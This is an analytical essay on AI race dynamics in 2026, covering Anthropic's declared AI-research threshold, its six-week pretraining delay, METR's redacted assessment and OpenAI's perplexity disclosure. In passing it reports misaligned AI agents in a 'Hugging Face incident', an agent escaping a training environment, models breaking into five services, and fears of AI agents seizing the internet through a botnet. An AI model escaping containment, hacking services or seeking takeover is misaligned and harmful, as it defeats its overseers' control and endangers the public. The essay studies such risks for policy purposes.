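Anthropic had warned of the danger before it said the threshold had been met. In June, it said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, because it saw signs inside the company that AI was starting to build its own successors. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI published a similar memo the following week.

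On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was contributing more to AI research. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a group of misaligned AI agents (agents pursuing goals their developers did not intend) might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

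He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He thought researchers could now study the dangerous behaviour directly, and that an extra year or two would let them reduce the risk a great deal. If he is right, stopping far below a threshold wastes time that would be more useful close to it. Waiting until models are close makes it more important to know where the threshold is, but it also leaves less room for error.

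Anthropic committed to taking only the first of his three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then between governments. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes an earlier argument by Anthropic that a pause by a single company would mostly change which company was in front.

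In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's call for a slowdown with METR's finding that development at Anthropic had doubled in speed. A change of course in mid-September could hardly have shown up in the results by then, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether he meant it.

### Three drafts in two weeks

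Anthropic declared in the documents for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions of these documents. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

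The share sale makes the timing of the disclosure hard to interpret. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about important risks, so Anthropic may have disclosed the crossing earlier and more plainly because of securities law than it would have under its safety policy alone. Without the sale, competitors might have learned about the crossing later.

Investors could also see the same fact as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, the threshold at which Anthropic promised extra care is also a milestone in its business plan. In this case, the prize for winning rises with the danger, a link that Abraham and colleagues' model leaves out.

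Anthropic based the threshold on what it expected from future models. By the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research that caused the speedup is already over. Declaring a threshold met in advance leaves time to prepare, much as Karnofsky's proposed buffer would. But rivals cannot check a forecast the way they can check a test score, and Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

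### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage in full. According to the passage, Anthropic mainly wants the extra time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

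Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, ABC News, 2026).

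Crossing the threshold may not have caused the delay, although Anthropic announced the two only 20 days apart. Amodei did not mention the threshold in the passage about the delay, and Anthropic's policy does not require a halt when a model crosses it. Under the policy, Anthropic does plan security projects and alignment tests at that point, which resemble the work that the delay makes time for. The same internal evidence of rapid progress may have led to both decisions. If so, the threshold may have had little effect of its own, even though the knowledge behind it led to restraint.

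The delay also went further than Anthropic's written promises. Its policy commits it to delay mainly when it is clearly ahead or when every relevant competitor is demonstrably careful. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, though only for six weeks. A rival relying on either document would have underestimated Anthropic's willingness to delay.

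### How much did the delay cost?

Amodei's announcement described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of progress is about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the rate used earlier, and only one point separated the top two companies' models in June. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a company that waits six weeks gives up as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks.

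How much waiting lowers a company's chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is. In the earlier invented case, dropping every precaution saves six months. If one of two evenly matched developers in that case waits six weeks, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to about 39 percent when decisiveness is 2, and to about 20 percent when it is 6. When decisiveness is 6, a developer that started six weeks ahead would fall from about 80 percent to 50 percent by waiting that long.

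A company that chooses to wait probably believes that small leads don't decide the race, that it has a lead to spare, or that its rivals are slowing down too. Anthropic had some reason to believe each of these. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considered Anthropic the leader in September, and OpenAI had paused some of its own training in August and September.

Anthropic may also have given up less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that using the announcement as cover for this would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. A third sees the transfer of researchers as a sign that the delay is part of a larger sacrifice. The transfer is some evidence for that, since it is harder to explain as part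 of a normal training schedule, but outsiders still can't tell how many weeks later the next model will appear.

Investors did not seem alarmed either. ABC News reported that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its share sale, the largest on record, and that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. The sale had already closed, so fear of putting off buyers could not have affected the announcement. The rise is evidence against the idea that investors will always punish restraint, though one day's price movement doesn't show that they welcomed the delay.

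The 14-day wait could matter more than the delay if AI research keeps speeding up. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and immediately starts helping to build the next one. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16 percent. If the cycle shortened to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it by up to 47 percent. The true effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping during the wait. Still, a fixed wait suits this kind of danger because it slows development most when development is fastest.

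### How rivals and governments responded

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September call, according to Karpf. It's hard to say that the call changed either man's mind. In July, Altman had said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, and 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, had backed a public appeal to pace frontier development. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a joint pause with his staff.

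OpenAI also had practical reasons to slow down. Its own models had caused the Hugging Face incident, and an agent escaped from a training environment again in September. Demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of that power to serve customers.

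On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It came out on the same day as Amodei's announcement, so neither statement is good evidence of a response to the other.

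Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement to respect a limit that nobody has located could be as unreliable as the pledges in the climate experiments.

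Altman and Brockman also argued that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Both statements fit the coordination game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same. The two companies' pauses are somewhat better evidence for the coordination game, because each company had to give something up to pause.

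Governments have done more to make restraint verifiable than to require it. The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, and the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's training runs. In his second essay, Amodei calls for laws that would limit them, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

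His proposals are less attractive to Chinese developers. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese developer could reasonably see this as the front-runner asking others to slow down while it protects its lead. Karpf makes a similar point about Anthropic and its American competitors. A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to preserve the developers' current ranking, and Anthropic was ahead when it called for one.

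A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the gap with China might explain the American companies' new caution. The commenter thinks Chinese developers have started to fall behind because American companies have made it harder to train new models on the outputs of American ones. If so, the restraint may have come partly from a wider lead rather than from the threshold. Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this for a leader that can see how far behind its rivals are.

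### Did any crossing spur a rival?

There is no clear case in which a developer announced that it had reached a threshold and a rival then cut its precautions, but this could have happened without being noticed. If a rival had decided in mid-November to hurry, it would have begun by moving staff, buying computing power or shortening its tests, and outsiders would have seen little of that. The models it released in the following weeks would have been well under way before that decision.

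Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the damage comes from Anthropic's whole strategy of trying to lead on both capability and safety. Anthropic hopes its lead will draw rivals into competing on safety, but the lead also draws them into a race to superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and says a company in second place can still influence others' safety practices, though less strongly. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on being first.

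This criticism concerns Anthropic's position in the race, so it would apply even if the company had never defined a threshold. The threshold matters here only if the declaration told rivals something new. By November, both companies had been warning about self-improving AI for five months, so OpenAI probably learned little about what was possible. A smaller developer that had doubted whether AI could speed up research so much would have learned more from the declaration.

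The Hugging Face incident probably influenced a rival more than any declared threshold did. Amodei cited OpenAI's failure as a reason for Anthropic to slow down. Tan's model predicts that such a warning shot would change nothing, but at least one company seems to have changed its view, although it took another two and a half months to act.

### Five crossings and two companies

Five of these cases involved a formal threshold that a developer had definitely or possibly reached: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent for biology, GPT-5.5 and Astra for hacking, and Anthropic's research threshold. In all five, the developer then took some extra precaution. This is limited evidence that developers reliably do so. Even if the cases were independent, a developer that took precautions only 55 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of doing so five times in a row. The cases aren't independent,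 because they all come from two companies that watch each other closely.

Outsiders also learn mainly about the threshold crossings that companies choose to disclose. If developers took precautions at half of their crossings and disclosed only those, the public record would show precautions every time. Anthropic declared in an amended share filing that it had crossed its research threshold, which shows how easily a crossing could go unnoticed.

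None of the cases provides a fair comparison, which would need similar developers that reached the same capability without knowing it, or whose rivals didn't find out. The cases also don't test whether a known threshold gives rivals a common stopping point, because each company applied its own threshold and none had agreed with the others on where to stop. Both 2026 pauses were by companies at or near the front, so they are weak evidence of what a developer months behind would do.

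By the time Anthropic makes its decision in January, OpenAI may have released a stronger model, and Anthropic's security and alignment work may still be unfinished. If Anthropic kept waiting then, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than its waiting during the first six weeks, when it was probably ahead.

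## Who should see evaluation results?

In an early November filing for investors, Anthropic said that it might soon meet its AI research threshold, and anyone at OpenAI could read that the same day. Rivals usually learn something from evaluation results too, whoever the results are meant for, and they can learn several things from a single result.

Suppose a developer reports that its newest model can carry out a month-long AI research project without help. A rival could take four messages from the report:

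- **The system is dangerous.** The rival may hold back if its own model is near the same point and it expects the developer to hold back as well.
- **The capability can be built.** A rival that had doubted this may now start trying.
- **Its maker is ahead.** A rival close behind may trim its precautions to catch up, while one far behind may give up or gamble.
- **A certain method works.** If the report explains what produced the improvement, the rival can copy it and save months, whatever it thinks about the danger.

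A rival who learns the method behind a result knows how to reach a goal as well as that somebody has reached it. A developer can usually leave the method out of a report. It is harder to separate a warning from evidence of feasibility, because a warning that a system is dangerous also reveals that someone has built it.

### What success and silence reveal

Economists have studied research races in which nobody knows at the start whether the goal is achievable. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) points out that in such a race, a competitor's progress discourages a firm by putting it behind, but also encourages it by giving it reason to think the problem is easier than it feared.

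An invented example shows when each effect is stronger. A laggard thinks there is a 30 percent chance that today's methods can automate AI research. Trying would cost 3, and succeeding first would be worth 8. The expected return is 2.4, which is less than the cost, so the laggard doesn't try. Then the leader announces that it has succeeded. If coming second is worth 5, the laggard now expects to gain more than the cost and starts work. If coming second is worth only 2, it still doesn't try.

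Showing that a technology is feasible encourages competitors to pursue it when second place is profitable, but discourages them when the winner takes nearly everything. AI companies in second place currently earn a great deal, so the first case is more realistic for them.

A laggard can also learn from the leader's silence. Suppose the laggard thinks a goal has a 50 percent chance of being feasible and that, if it is feasible, the leader had a 60 percent chance of reaching it by now. If the leader would certainly have announced a success, its silence lowers the laggard's estimate of feasibility to 29 percent. If the leader had a 50 percent chance of hiding a success, the estimate falls only to 41 percent. If the leader would certainly have hidden a success, the laggard learns nothing from its silence.

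Suddenly ceasing to publish can even alert rivals. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway (1994) describes how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Redactions can reveal information in the same way. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has found a powerful new training method. Suppose also that the company would redact the relevant page 90 percent of the time if it had found one and 30 percent of the time if it hadn't. If the rival sees the redaction, it should raise its estimate from 50 to 75 percent. A company can avoid this by always redacting the same categories of information, whatever they contain.

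*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) examines when the organiser of an innovation contest should tell contestants how the others are doing. The timing matters because news of progress makes laggards more confident that the goal can be reached but less confident that they will win. The organiser in the paper wants as much effort as possible from the contestants. A government worried about an AI race might want less haste, so it would have to reverse some of the paper's advice.

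### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a recent example of these trade-offs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

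METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

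Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. To avoid helping competitors, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR had better reasons than the public evidence for settling on about two, but it couldn't publish most of them. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the public figure of 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models, which might mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests. Readers with only the public evidence could therefore believe that little had changed or that progress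 had nearly tripled in speed.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks may matter even more, because it bears on how fast progress will be from here. If progress continues at twice the old pace, the next year will bring as much as two years did before, and if it speeds up steadily from two to four times the old pace, the next year will bring as much as three. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that no bottleneck is visible, but outsiders can't examine the argument for it.

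The facts that would help a competitor are often the ones the public needs to judge the danger. For example, an estimate of algorithmic progress shows a rival how much improvement there is to find, but the public also needs it to predict how soon a model might cross the next threshold.

The redactions did little to hide that AI can speed up AI research. The same day, an Associated Press report on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), told a general audience that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier. The next day, using only the public version, Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

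This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A competitor could have been just as surprised. The redactions would slow down a rival trying to copy Anthropic, but wouldn't reduce its motivation to try.

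### What a reviewer can and can't tell the public

Confidential review revealed information that Anthropic's own publications did not contain. METR read the private version of the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public version that the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

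METR had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers at least know that something is missing and roughly what it is. Anthropic had shown METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who sees both drafts can tell whether the redactions change the argument.

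A company can get around this protection by leaving evidence out from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* comments on the quality of the evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic had good reason to leave evidence out.

The reviewer's independence matters a lot when nobody else can check the work. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

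### OpenAI's pretraining record

Seventeen days after METR's assessment appeared, OpenAI published a kind of figure that most developers keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. He conceded that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

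A base model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Log-perplexity measures how well it does on text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N pieces,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

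OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

The post also connects some scores to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

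A competitor can learn a lot from these scores about what is feasible. Some people had suspected that pretraining was plateauing, and within hours Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the scores as evidence from inside a closed lab that it wasn't. A company that had been moving money out of pretraining might well move some back. But the scores don't show how OpenAI achieved them, so a rival would still have to find the methods for itself.

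The scores are also less useful for telling who is ahead than one might expect. The test uses OpenAI's own code, which competitors presumably can't run their models on, and companies divide text into pieces in different ways. Mowshowitz raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but he thinks it doesn't matter much at first. He most wants to see how each company's scores change over time. In a race, it is even an advantage that the scores can't be compared between companies, since the public can see progress speeding up without each company learning the exact size of its lead. But developers would need comparable scores if they wanted to agree on a common limit.

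The scores also don't show where a danger threshold lies. Base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the finished models improved enormously through later training. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden bend in the graph may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

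OpenAI disclosed more about its rate of progress than Anthropic did and published the numbers, but it chose which ones to publish. METR could look through Anthropic's data and form its own view. Neither company has both published its numbers and let an outside group look through its data.

### Who learns what

Full publication and secrecy are only two of the options. The table shows who would learn each of the four kinds of knowledge under five arrangements.

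| Arrangement | How strong the developer is | Where the threshold is | How likely or bad the harm is | What can be built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone, often with the method |
| Publishing thresholds but not scores | Everyone, roughly, after a crossing | Everyone | Nobody | Everyone, after a crossing |
| Confidential outside review | Reviewers in detail, everyone in outline | Reviewers, and everyone if they publish it | Reviewers in detail, everyone in outline | Reviewers in detail, everyone in outline |
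| Reporting to a government | That government | That government | That government | That government |
| Simultaneous exchange | The rivals taking part | The rivals taking part | The rivals taking part | The rivals taking part |

Publishing thresholds without scores would give companies a shared stopping point, which is the knowledge most likely to help. But a company that announces it has crossed a threshold also reveals something about its strength, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams are at full enmity and each knows only its own capability, drawn from between 0 and 2. If both are above 1.5, each thinks it is probably well ahead, so the average risk of disaster is only about 8 percent. If both then announce that they have passed 1.5, each learns that its rival is close behind or slightly ahead. Both cut safety sharply, and the average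 risk rises to 83 percent.

The model exaggerates the effect because it leaves out luck and treats 1.5 as an ordinary score. If 1.5 were a danger threshold, the same announcements would also give both teams a reason to stop. The model is still a good argument for announcing early warnings together with the accompanying precautions, so that rivals learn about a team's strength and its restraint at the same time.

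Simultaneous exchange addresses a different problem, which is that nobody wants to publish first. Suppose two developers each gain 1 if both publish their results. If only one publishes, it loses 2 and the other gains 2. Each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither publishes. Suppose instead that they send their results to a third party, which releases them only when it has both sets. A developer that sends its results gains 1 if the other does too and loses nothing otherwise, so neither has a reason to withhold them.

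The third party could tell both companies only whether either of them had come within an agreed distance of a threshold, which would reveal much less about who was ahead than the full results would. The arrangement would still need inspectors, because a company could submit scores from a weaker model than its best. It also wouldn't cover any rival that didn't join.

No exchange of this kind seems to exist yet, but some of the groundwork does. Altman says developers agreed under the White House accord to establish standards and best practices, and he thinks discussing perplexity could contribute. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own scores, as OpenAI had already done without any guarantee that they would follow.

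### Governments as readers

Unlike METR, a government can stop a release. It can also, at least in principle, keep evaluation results secret from a developer's competitors. But a government may itself be in the race. If ministers see evidence that a domestic company can automate AI research, they might restrain the company, or they might give it more computing power before a foreign rival catches up.

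In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a less voluntary practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

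The public learns very little from this arrangement. In early November, the administration was declining to release information about how the arrangement worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Testing before release also comes late for automated AI research, because a model can speed up its developer's work for months before anyone outside the company uses it.

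Britain relies more on developers' goodwill. The Foreign Office told an MP on 3 December, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, had reported in September that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. A voluntary system works only while developers cooperate, and they are least likely to cooperate when the results might be embarrassing or commercially valuable.

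METR's redactions have tested how much a legislature can learn about a company. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the redacted material could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

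In a reply published the same day under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. That seems logically right, since a competitor learns nothing from a document that stays confidential. Anthropic might still fear a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional reader. If each of 20 readers had a 1 percent chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent.

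News of accidents may be the easiest thing for governments to share with each other. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Accident reports mainly spread knowledge about harm. They could warn both sides about a failure that neither had expected, without revealing test scores or training methods. But they can also reveal what a model is capable of. When OpenAI's models broke into five services in July, anyone who heard about it learned that the models were hard to contain and good at hacking.

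### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share its knowledge in exchange for a laggard's agreement not to race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager examine pacts of this kind, in which the leader shares technology. The obvious precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

The following example uses this reference's own figures. As in the earlier models, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity is 0.8, so losing safely is worth 0.2. If the laggard holds back, the leader wins safely. If the laggard gambles, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, but half of those wins end in disaster.

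| | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard holds back, nothing shared | 1 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Laggard gambles | 0.82 | 0.26 | 10% |
| Pact: leader shares, laggard holds back | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0% |

The side that is behind gambles if there is no pact. A pact removes the risk and leaves both sides better off, even though they strongly dislike each other.

What the leader shares can undermine the pact. If it shares methods that raise the laggard's chance of winning to 40 percent, the laggard can get 0.32 by breaking the pact, and the risk of disaster rises to 20 percent. Safety knowledge is less dangerous to share but can also undermine the pact. If it halves the failure rate of the laggard's system, breaking the pact is worth 0.31 to the laggard, slightly more than keeping it, although the risk of disaster falls from 10 to 5 percent.

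The leader does better to share benefits that don't help anyone race, such as new medicines or access to a model it runs on its own computers. The leader can stop supplying these if the laggard cheats, but it can't take back a training method it has shared. The leader also needs to verify that the laggard is holding back, so the laggard has to let someone examine its systems.

### What secrecy costs

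Too little information can also make rivals hurry. In the 1950s, the United States built missiles to counter a Soviet arsenal that was mostly imaginary, and AI developers could make the same mistake. A company can see its competitors' released models but has to guess how capable their unreleased ones are. If it guesses too high, it may give up precautions to close a gap that doesn't exist.

The public can also underestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when internal models are included. Voters and legislators who saw only the public record would have had little reason to prepare for it. This is why he backs journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

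Secrecy also protects companies from awkward questions that have little to do with helping competitors. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A rough percentage would have revealed a good deal about how seriously Anthropic takes its promises, and probably very little that would help a rival train a better model.

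Anthropic has a stake in who sees evaluation results, because its promise to match careful competitors applies only when it has strong evidence that they are careful. If those competitors redact as much as Anthropic does, it will have that evidence only if it trusts the same kind of confidential reviewer that it asks everyone else to trust.
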